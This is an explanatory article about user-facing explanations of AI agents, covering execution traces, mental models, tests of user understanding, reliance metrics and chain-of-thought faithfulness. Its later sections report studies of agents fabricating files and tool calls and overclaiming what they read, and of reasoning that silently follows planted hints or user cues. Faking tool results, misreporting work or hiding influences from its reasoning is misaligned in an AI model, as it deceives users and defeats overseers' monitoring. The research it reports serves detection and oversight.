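# Making AI systems comprehensible to their users: choosing signals and turning them into explanations

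## What is a user-facing explanation of an AI system, and what is it for?

A user-facing explanation of an AI system tells the person using it what the system did or why. That person is rarely an engineer. A nurse reading a recommended dose, a teacher who asked the system to price a school trip, and a programmer who asked it to fix a bug all have to decide what to do with an output without being able to inspect how it was produced. The system produces far more information about its own workings than any of them could read, so someone has to select part of it and present it in a form they can use.

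Most of these systems now run on language models, programs that generate text piece by piece by calculating what is likely to follow the text so far. A chatbot only produces text, while an *agent* pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and using tools, such as a web browser or a booking form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on their environment and on the systems they connect to. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong sentence, but when an agent buys the wrong item, the purchase has already been made by the time the user sees the mistake.

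An agent's *execution trace* is the time-ordered record of its actions and of what its tools returned. The language model also writes working text, called the *chain of thought*, in which it breaks the task down and decides on a next step. Some products hide the chain of thought and instead display a *reasoning summary*, a shorter text that a second model often writes. A *signal* is any recorded or measurable trace of what the system did or computed, such as a tool call, a confidence score, or a line of written reasoning.

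### A school trip to the aquarium

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and 6 adults. She gives the ages because she expects children to pay less. She reviews the agent's actions, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits her budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. When she arrives, she owes a surcharge because the agent bought tickets for state residents and not all of her pupils qualified.

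The price met every requirement the teacher had stated, which the paper calls *task-valid*, but it was not *user-valid* because it was wrong for her circumstances. A more capable model would not solve this problem by itself, since an agent that always finds a task-valid answer can still miss a fact that only the user knows.

The log below is a made-up version of the case, with invented prices in dollars. In this version, the school is just across the state line, so none of the children are residents.

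```
01  search     "aquarium group ticket prices"   9 results
02  open       aquarium website                 loaded
03  click      "Accept cookies"                 banner closed
04  open       "Tickets and prices"             child, resident 12


child, non-resident 18


adult 25


weekends +1 per person
05  reasoning  "The children are 7 to 9, so the child price applies."
06  open       "Book tickets"                   form loaded
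07  set        day = weekday                    accepted
08  set        child ticket = resident          accepted
09  set        children = 50                    subtotal 600
10  set        adults = 6                       total 750
11  capture    screenshot of order page         saved
12  answer     "Tickets for 50 children and 6 adults cost 750 dollars."
```

At the resident price, the total is 50 × 12 + 6 × 25 = 750 dollars. At the non-resident price, it is 50 × 18 + 6 × 25 = 1,050 dollars. A weekend visit adds 56 dollars to either total. The teacher didn't give an address or a date, so four totals fit her request (750, 806, 1,050 and 1,106), and the agent returned one of them.

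She cannot tell from the answer alone that any other total exists, because $750 is a believable price for 56 people and she has nothing to compare it with.

The error is in line 8 of the log, but nothing marks it as an error. The form accepted the entry like the others, and checking the price against the website would not have helped, because the website does list that price. The one line of written reasoning is about the children's ages, which the teacher had already thought about. It doesn't mention where they live, which she hadn't considered. To catch the error, she would have to notice the word "resident", ask what the alternative was, find the second child price in line 4 and redo the multiplication. An interface that only displays the trace depends on users, in the paper's words, to "notice and verify decisions that they did not think to pre-specify".

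Users of a real agent have missed such things. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm an agent called Magentic-UI, which browses the web and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. One task asked how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct figure.

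This agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, the opposite of the teacher's residency assumption. Two participants noticed, one because the software prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Aquarium prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation (the average, the maximum, or weekends only). The study cannot give a rate for ordinary use because the numbers are small, the researchers picked tasks that sometimes cause errors, and participants were juggling three tasks at once. It does show that attentive, technically literate people can miss an assumption displayed on their screens. The researchers conclude that a list of steps detailed enough to expose such errors is too long to read, while a summary of the overall process can hide them.

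### Available, interpretable, comprehensible

In one common sense of the word, a system is *transparent* when information about it is available. It is *interpretable* when a specialist can work out its mechanism, and *comprehensible* when the intended user understands it. The teacher's agent was transparent because the teacher had the whole log, but it was not comprehensible.

Researchers use these words differently. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, roughly follows the division above. It uses *transparency* for disclosure, down to the model's parameters, *interpretability* for a quality of the model itself that often concerns experts or auditors, and *explainability* for the understanding of people in general, including average users. *Before the Clinic* (2025), on AI in healthcare, uses *interpretability* for how well an ordinary user can intuit the cause of a decision, and *understandability*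 for knowing how the system works in general. Practitioners also differ on what transparency means and for whom. Among the builders of multi-agent systems interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), some took it to mean telling users what a tool can and cannot do, while others took it to mean that developers can see exactly what an agent is working on and with what context.

*Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of how specialists and users need different explanations. A system recommends changing a patient's medication, and a standard attribution method called SHAP divides the recommendation among the inputs (age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15). A specialist can use these scores to check which inputs the model relies on, but the clinician wants to know why the change makes sense for this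 patient, which the scores don't explain. Meske and colleagues propose systems that answer the clinician's question in ordinary language, drawing on medical knowledge and established care protocols. Where appropriate, these systems would prioritize plausibility in context over strict correspondence with the algorithm.

That last step can produce a rationale that is sound pharmacology but has no connection with what moved the model's output. The rationale would read just as well if the model had used a wrong kidney value. This hardly matters to a student learning about dosage, but it matters a great deal to a clinician deciding whether to follow this recommendation. So an explanation of a system needs to be more than clear. It is *faithful* if it matches what the system did and, where it gives reasons, what caused the behaviour. It is *complete* if it covers everything that influenced the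 behaviour. "The agent used the prices on the aquarium's website" is faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the choice that cost the teacher 300 dollars.

### The designer's model, the system image and the user's model

How comprehensible a system is depends on the user's *mental model*, the internal picture of how the system works that a person uses to predict what it will do. The concept comes from cognitive psychology. According to *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), people build mental models by interacting with a system, influenced by what they already know and expect.

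The design researcher Donald Norman gave the usual account of how a product shapes this picture. His essay *Design as Communication* returns to a three-part diagram he first published in 1986. The *designer's model* is the designer's conception of how the product works, and the *user's model* is the user's conception. The *system image* is the product itself and whatever comes with it, such as manuals and help pages. The designer never talks to the user directly, so everything the user learns has to come through the system image, which the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* likens to a text that is open to interpretation.

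When the system image leaves a gap, people fill it with their own explanations, which Norman observes tend to be wrong where evidence is missing. In *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice*, Eiband, Schneider and colleagues describe a commercial fitness app whose algorithm put together weekly training plans without showing users how. Some users thought human coaches were behind the plans and called customer service to ask the coaches for better workouts. Others, when the algorithm chose short workouts so that they could recover, did two or three days' worth in one session, at some risk of injury. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) reports that users of image generators also rely on simple folk theories, which are good enough for basic use but unreliable beyond it.

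Norman wrote in a 1983 article that mental models usually are not accurate but must be functional. Eiband and colleagues remark that nobody needs circuit theory to work a light switch. Similarly, the teacher didn't need to know anything about language models, only that the agent picks a value and carries on when her request leaves something open. She probably pictured something closer to a human assistant who would have asked her, and she found no reason in the answer or the log to change that picture.

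Norman's scheme fits AI agents less well because it assumes that the designer has a sound model for the product to convey. The people who built the teacher's agent chose its tools and interface, but they didn't decide what should go into line 8, and they may not know why the agent put "resident" there. Somebody has to use the signals to establish what happened in a particular run before anybody can explain it. Much of the system image is also now text that a model generates afresh on each run, and that text can be wrong. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) found that the user's mental model was the one design concern that earlier research on software agents had not discussed in depth, and counts it as an open challenge.

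### What people do with an explanation

Users want to *predict* what a system will do. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, the list of files that version-control software skips. If that is wrong, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. Prediction also lets people and systems work together. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) adopt the rule from studies of teamwork that a machine teammate must be predictable, take direction, and signal its status and intentions.

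They also want to *correct* it. Magentic-UI lets a user edit the plan, take over the browser and refuse a payment, but these controls help only users who have found the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a user of an agent needs to know: what it is doing now, why it made a decision, which tools it used and with what inputs, where to step in, and whether a step can be undone. The last of these determines how useful the explanation is to the teacher, who can correct line 8 with one click before the purchase.

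Users also have to decide when to rely on an output. *Overreliance* is accepting an output that is wrong or does not suit the user's needs. *Calibrated reliance* is accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Giving users more information does not automatically produce calibrated reliance. One participant in the Seattle Aquarium task saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Finding out whether an explanation changes what people accept requires an experiment, because asking them whether they found it clear does not measure that.

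Lastly, people affected by a decision may want to *contest* it. Eiband and colleagues read the European Union's data protection regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and a right to opt out of them. Mueller and colleagues cite four obstacles that Ed Felten distinguished in 2017. An algorithm may be confidential; it may be too complex for a layperson to follow; it may use defensible information but still reach unreasonable or discriminatory decisions; or people may understand how it works but want to know how that fits with law or morality. A simpler explanation helps with complexity but does little about secrecy. In the last two cases, understanding the algorithm is the starting point for a dispute.

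The same run can therefore require different explanations. The teacher about to pay needs one sentence about residency. A school administrator disputing the surcharge a month later needs line 8 itself and evidence that nobody at the school chose that setting.

### Three operations

Turning a record like the aquarium log into something the teacher can use takes three operations. The first is *selecting signals*. Cookies and screenshots don't affect the price, while the choice of day changes it by 56 dollars and the choice of child ticket by 300. A search for errors would have missed line 8 because no step failed. Line 8 stands out only when compared with the unused 18-dollar price in line 4.

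Someone also has to choose a *level of abstraction*. An abstraction shortens a description by treating different cases as the same. "The agent filled in the booking form" accurately describes lines 6 to 10, but it would also describe a booking for non-residents, so it omits the difference that matters. "The agent priced the children as state residents" is hardly longer and includes that difference.

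The remaining step is *assembling an account* that relates the chosen pieces to one another. Many interfaces leave this to the user. *HANSEL* (2026) points out that when source pages and execution traces appear separately, users have to find the relevant information and work out how it connects to the agent's actions. For example, a link to the aquarium's price page would show the teacher both child prices but not which one the agent used. An assembled account could read, "On a weekday the tickets cost 750 dollars if all 50 children live in the state, and 1,050 if none do." This account draws on five of the log's twelve lines. It shows the teacher that the price depends on where her pupils live, which she knows, while she can still change the order.

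## How can one tell whether a user has understood the system?

Suppose the teacher reads the sentence about how the price depends on residency, says that she understands, and pays. She may have an accurate picture of what the agent did, or she may have skimmed the sentence and found it plausible. Researchers use several tests to tell the difference, and the same person can pass one and fail another. For the aquarium booking, they might look like this:

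| Test | A question for the teacher |
|---|---|
| Predict the next output | The same agent is about to price a museum visit, and the museum charges local children less. Which ticket will it choose? |
| Predict the output after a change | If your request had said that the pupils live across the state line, what total would the agent have given? |
| Predict failure | Which of these ten requests will the agent get wrong? |
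| Describe how it works | What does the agent do when your request leaves something open? |
| Rate your own understanding | From 1 to 7, how well do you understand how the agent arrived at the price? |

A researcher can check the teacher's predictions and her description against the system. The rating takes only seconds to collect, but the researcher cannot check it this way.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

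In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave both a description test and a prediction test to 124 people who didn't study computer science and had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent that had learned a simple war game by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with points as the reward). The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and on each turn must attack whatever is in one of four quadrants. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when the tank or its friends are damaged.

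All participants saw the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the map, predicted the target and gave a reason, and then saw what the agent did. A control group saw nothing else. Another group also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the features of the game that most affected the agent's calculations. A third saw *reward bars*, which split the agent's predicted score for each target into six kinds of gain and loss, such as damage to an enemy fort. The last group saw both. At the end, participants wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked them against a rubric. Each of four basic concepts earned 25 percent, with small additions for finer points and small deductions for errors.

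The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), while the groups with only one explanation did not. The group with both had no such advantage in its predictions. Prediction accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group best. Some people with both explanations complained of having too much to take in, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

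A user can correctly predict a single move with a crude rule. On the sixth decision, one control participant correctly picked a target "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". That rule fails on the tenth and twelfth decisions, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and where no group beat the 25 percent expected from guessing. So a user with a wrong mental model still gets full marks on a prediction test whenever that model happens to predict the agent's move, and the average score depends heavily on which situations the researchers picked.

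Users' descriptions of a system can show knowledge that their predictions of its behavior do not. During training, the agent had sometimes moved at random and hit its own side, and its estimates still included heavy penalties for this even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight participants noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the reward bars. Someone could have predicted the trained agent's moves well without knowing about the flaw, because the agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option.

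A description test has its own weakness because participants can borrow the wording of the explanation. The researchers had introduced the reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars. Some of those 36 had presumably understood the agent, but others may have repeated that description.

### Giving partial credit for a wrong prediction

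The prediction test may have found so little because it marked every answer as either right or wrong. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, looked for a finer measure. Their 86 participants watched an agent play tic-tac-toe on a 36-square board, where four in a row wins, and then predicted four of its moves. Ten people got the first move right, three the second and three the third, while about nine in ten got the fourth. When almost everyone fails or succeeds, the scores can't show whether one explanation works better than another.

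Koujalgi and colleagues give partial credit according to the agent's own view of the options. Let *V*(*a*) be the value the agent assigns to an action *a*, let *â* be the action it chose, and let *aᵢ* be the action that participant *i* predicted. Then

loss in value = *V*(*â*) − *V*(*aᵢ*)

A second measure, loss in rank, counts how many places the predicted action stands below the chosen one in the agent's ordering. The agent valued its best and second-best squares at 0.2118 and 0.2009 on the first prediction, and at 0.2438 and 0.2011 on the second. A participant who picked the second-best square loses one rank in both cases, but loses 0.0109 in value on the first and 0.0427 on the second, where the agent's values were further apart. Partial credit changed scores most on the second prediction, where about 62 percent of participants had chosen the same wrong square, which the agent ranked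 among its four best.

The eight groups had each seen a different combination of charts, and even the finer marking showed only one significant difference between them. On the first move, people with one pair of charts predicted worse than the others (p = 0.042). A single result at that level, among several comparisons, is weak evidence. When the researchers applied the same measures to the data from the tank game, they found no differences between the groups there either, so coarse marking was probably not what hid the benefit of the explanations.

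Some of the lopsided scores also reflect the game and not the marking. The fourth move won the game, so anyone who knew the rules could predict it without knowing anything about this agent. The method also works only if the system gives a value for each option it turned down. If it outputs only its choice, a prediction can only be marked right or wrong.

### Changing the input and looking for failures

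Changing the input helps to distinguish mental models that give the same prediction for the original case. One user might believe that the booking agent always takes the cheapest ticket, and another that it takes whichever ticket the form lists first. If the resident ticket is cheapest and listed first, both users would predict "resident". If the form lists the non-resident ticket first instead, their predictions differ. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, mentions an experiment in which a task based on manipulating the input revealed differences that an ordinary prediction task had not.

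This test covers only the changes that the researcher thinks of, and the aquarium booking went wrong because of a factor that the teacher had not considered. Agents built on language models may also respond differently to the same request on different runs, so a researcher would have to run the changed request many times to find out what the correct prediction is.

A user can also predict ordinary outputs well without knowing where the system fails. Mueller and colleagues say a good mental model should include a system's limits and boundary conditions. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice such a limit in systems that answer questions about pictures. They created the limit by removing the colour from the picture for half of the items before the system received it, while participants always saw the colour version.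 They kept only questions that the system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in grey, so the missing colour was the likely cause of the errors.

Of the 160 participants, half saw only the system's answers and half also saw its explanations. If the explanations had worked, people who saw them would have rated the system lower specifically on recognizing colours when it had received a grey image. Instead, the explanations generally raised how competent people thought the system was, whether or not it had received the colours. One item suggests why. When asked what season a photograph showed, a system given the grey version answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The explanation mentions a colour that was not in the system's input, but people who see green trees in the photograph have little reason to suspect this.

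Each participant rated 32 items from several systems in mixed order, so the experiment doesn't show what people would learn from using one system for weeks. Any test of whether users can predict failures must also count false alarms, because a user who expects every answer to be wrong will catch all the errors.

It also helps to ask users about what an explanation leaves open. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared how well people understood the information an explanation stated with how well they handled information it left unspecified. The explanations people found easiest were those on which they did well with the stated information and badly with the rest. The teacher's sentence, for example, gives two weekday prices. If a researcher asks her what a Saturday visit would cost, the correct answer is that the sentence doesn't give that price.

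### Why people overrate their own understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each of four items works. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

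People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One reason people overestimate their understanding may be that they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. If so, someone who regularly gets good answers from a chatbot could sincerely claim to understand it without knowing how it produces them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another possible reason, which is that people believe they already know whatever they can easily look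 up or ask an AI.

The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports that users' ratings of their own understanding consistently fell when researchers asked them to apply it in practice. It also cites a case in which models with visible workings improved users' measured understanding but made no significant difference to how much they thought they understood. So users may rate their understanding highly when they have understood little, and may not rate it any higher when it improves.

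Having users explain the system before they rate their understanding of it may not make their ratings accurate. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for instance, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. The drop may therefore be partly a general loss of confidence, and the lower rating may be no better a guide to what a user knows about this particular system. Similar caution applies when people or other models rate how clear an explanatory narrative is.

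### Measuring how much people rely on the system

Even a user who understands the system may accept a wrong answer, so researchers also measure what people do with its advice. When the advice is a number, they can use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 40, receives the advice 80 and settles on 70. The weight is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, so the person moved three quarters of the way towards the advice. The weight is 0 if they ignored the advice, 1 if they adopted it completely, negative if they moved away from it, and undefined if their first estimate already matched it.

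The formula doesn't include the true answer. With the same weight of 0.75, the person in the example reduced their error from 38 to 8 if the truth is 78, but increased it from 5 to 25 if the truth is 45. A study therefore has to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice.

The same separation is needed when users only accept or reject answers. In this made-up example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

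| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Answers accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 96 |

Without explanations, the user accepts 87.5 percent of the AI's right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 97.5 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones. The user now overrelies on the AI more, and the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 37.5 points to 7.5, so acceptance hardly depends any more on whether the AI is right. A study that reported only correct judgements would show no effect from the explanations, because the user judges 80 percent of the answers correctly in both cases. A user who accepted every answer unread would also score 80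 percent.

With the explanations, users accept eight more right answers, but also eight more wrong ones. That is a bad trade if checking a rejected answer takes a minute and a wrong ticket costs 300 dollars, though it could be a good one if the errors are harmless and checking takes a long time.

Sieker and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI helped people classify texts and answer questions. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. Experiments that show users an AI's written reasoning also need to measure acceptance separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

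### Predicting the AI is different from making the decision

Asking people to predict an AI's decision is a *proxy task*, a stand-in for the decisions they would make with its help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from proxy tasks carry over to those decisions. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI was right on 75 percent of the plates. It supported its decision with either four plates it had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

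In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the plates for themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations (examples for half the plates and ingredients for the other half), 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the plates |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
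| Trust on a 5-point scale | Examples 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Examples 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

People who judged the plates themselves trusted the ingredient lists more and found them more helpful, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the examples. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI didn't differ between the two. A designer could not have predicted these differences from the prediction experiment, because accuracy there was practically the same for both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

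Explanations helped overall. People judged 46 percent of the plates correctly without the AI, 68 percent with its recommendation and 74 percent when they also saw an explanation. But they would also have scored about 74 percent by accepting every recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when judging a plate they can skip it and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that participants did this more often with the ingredient lists because the lists took more thought. This is an interpretation, since the experiments did not measure how closely people read.

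A small follow-up supports this. Eight of the 11 people who judged the plates while thinking aloud preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Thinking aloud is a standard method for observing users, but here it may have changed people's preferences by making them pay more attention to the explanations.

Weight of advice may have a related problem, because it requires users to make a first estimate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. Overreliance may therefore be lower in a study that collects first estimates than in ordinary use of the same product, where the AI's answer appears straight away.

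### Choosing a test

There is no standard set of tests. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems. Some studies evaluated users' understanding of a specific system, and others explored what people believe about a whole class of systems. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is.

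Researchers study users' understanding with methods such as interviews, thinking aloud, having participants teach the system's workings back to the researcher, comprehension scales, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting. Sanchez and colleagues point out that each rests on different assumptions about what counts as a mental model, so it is hard to compare results such as a drawing of a chatbot as a librarian and a score of 64 percent on a prediction test. The drawing may still be informative, since the review found that people understand AI systems through analogies and human traits as well as through ideas about how the systems behave or work internally. The teacher who pictured a human assistant had a mental model of this kind. To find out whether it would mislead her, a researcher could ask what she expects the agent to do when her request leaves something open.

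A test of understanding can also start from what the explanation should enable people to do. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined decisions made with an AI's help, such as choosing a drug dose or placing students in computer science courses. From the interviews they compiled 12 categories of information and 60 actions that people would take with that information, from opening a patient's record to calling a pharmacist. The list also includes changes of belief. The only action one doctor could name was trusting the application more, which is a poor sign of understanding if the application is wrong. Because the interviews used a mock-up that did not respond to clicks, the list shows only what people said they would do.

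Mansi and colleagues suggest that designers use the catalogue to write down which action each piece of information should lead to, and then check whether users take it. For the sentence about residency, the expected action is for a teacher to find out where her pupils live before she pays. A test would give some teachers a booking with the wrong ticket and others a booking with the right one, then count how many in the first group correct the ticket and how many in the second group change it.

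## What signals does an AI system give off, and what is each one evidence of?

The sentence about residency is based on the log of the agent's actions on the booking form. The agent's reasoning and closing message come from the same run, but neither includes the choice that cost the teacher money.

The source of a signal largely determines what it is evidence of. Ordinary software writes the log, while the language model writes its reasoning and its final message. Other signals are measurements that someone has to compute.

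### Actions and tool results

To open a web page, a language model must write a request for the software around it to carry out. That software returns the result and can save a record of each exchange, so line 8 of the aquarium log proves that the agent chose the resident ticket and that the form accepted it, whatever the agent later writes about the booking.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) used such records to find out which files coding agents had read. It counted a file as *touched* if a tool result contained at least one line found only in that file. A file name in a command did not count, because it doesn't show that any of the file's content reached the model.

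A record of actions doesn't include the agent's reasons or what it didn't do. The aquarium log, for example, doesn't show the point at which the agent could have asked where the pupils live. It's also easy to read too much into results, such as the word "accepted" in line 8.

Agents can also corrupt the record. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fabricates a file and reports that it downloaded it, which would fool anyone who checked only that the file exists. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, after OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log is therefore strong evidence only if the agent cannot write to it.

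### Retrieved sources

An agent that searches for information leaves a record of the pages it opened and the passages it received, which many products display as links beside the answer. The record shows that a passage reached the model, but not that the model used it. A reader can also check whether the passage supports the answer.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files and noted which lines an agent needed to see to recognize each one. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had received all of those lines, and 1.8 percent of the time otherwise. So even with all the necessary lines, they failed to report about one defect in six. Opening a file is even weaker evidence that an agent recognized a defect, because in 17.8 percent of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

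A link can also support a claim perfectly and still mislead, as with the 12-dollar child ticket on the aquarium's website.

### The chain of thought

A developer can save the chain of thought as the model writes it. It is the only signal so far that contains reasons in ordinary language, so it is tempting to use in an explanation. Whether it is faithful and whether reading it helps people judge answers are separate questions.

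One way to test faithfulness is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) describes 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut off the end of a model's reasoning or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue. Accuracy fell sharply on difficult benchmarks but hardly changed on easy ones, even when the researchers removed all of the reasoning. The written steps may therefore contribute little to the answer when the question is easy for the model.

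Researchers can also test whether a chain of thought is faithful by changing the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint at an answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, since nothing else in the question changed. A faithful chain of thought should then mention the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence of faithfulness.

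Both models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as having influenced the model if

*a*(hint) ≠ *a*(no hint) and *a*(hint) = the hinted answer,

where *a* is the answer the model chose. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

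| What Young added to the question | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---:|
| A claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A claim that a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A hidden-looking tag containing the "answer key" | 69.9% |
| A statement that the automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| A statement that the answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

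A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to compare. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

These percentages depend heavily on the method, so no single one describes how faithful a model is. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a different way of marking and possible updates to the model. Changing the marking alone made a large difference to his results. His main figures come from another language model that judged each chain of thought. When he instead searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases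 to a panel of models, the overall rate rose to 82.6 percent, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent.

Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

### Influences that arrive through tools

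In most hint experiments, the hint is part of the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, along with a cue to the user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Some cues stated the preference, and others left the model to infer it, for instance from the user's emails.

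Gema and colleagues recorded whether the answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. They kept only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. If *CFR* is the share of answers that follow the cue, and *VCR* is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision, then the share that follow the cue silently is

*UAR* = *CFR* × (1 − *VCR*)

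For example, if 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and the decision appears in the reasoning for 20 of those 50, *CFR* is 0.5, *VCR* is 0.4 and *UAR* is 0.3.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool rather than a message, and also when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the difference in silent cue-following for seven models but widened it for four.

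Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen tailored answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen untailored answer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when given the reasoning. Including the reasoning raised its score by at most 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

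The experiment shows whether the reasoning includes a decision, but not whether it produced the answer. A second judge model also gave higher rates for every model, although the pattern was the same. Still, the result is a problem for explanations of agents. The resident ticket was also an option that the teacher's agent found on a website, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the ticket.

### Newer models

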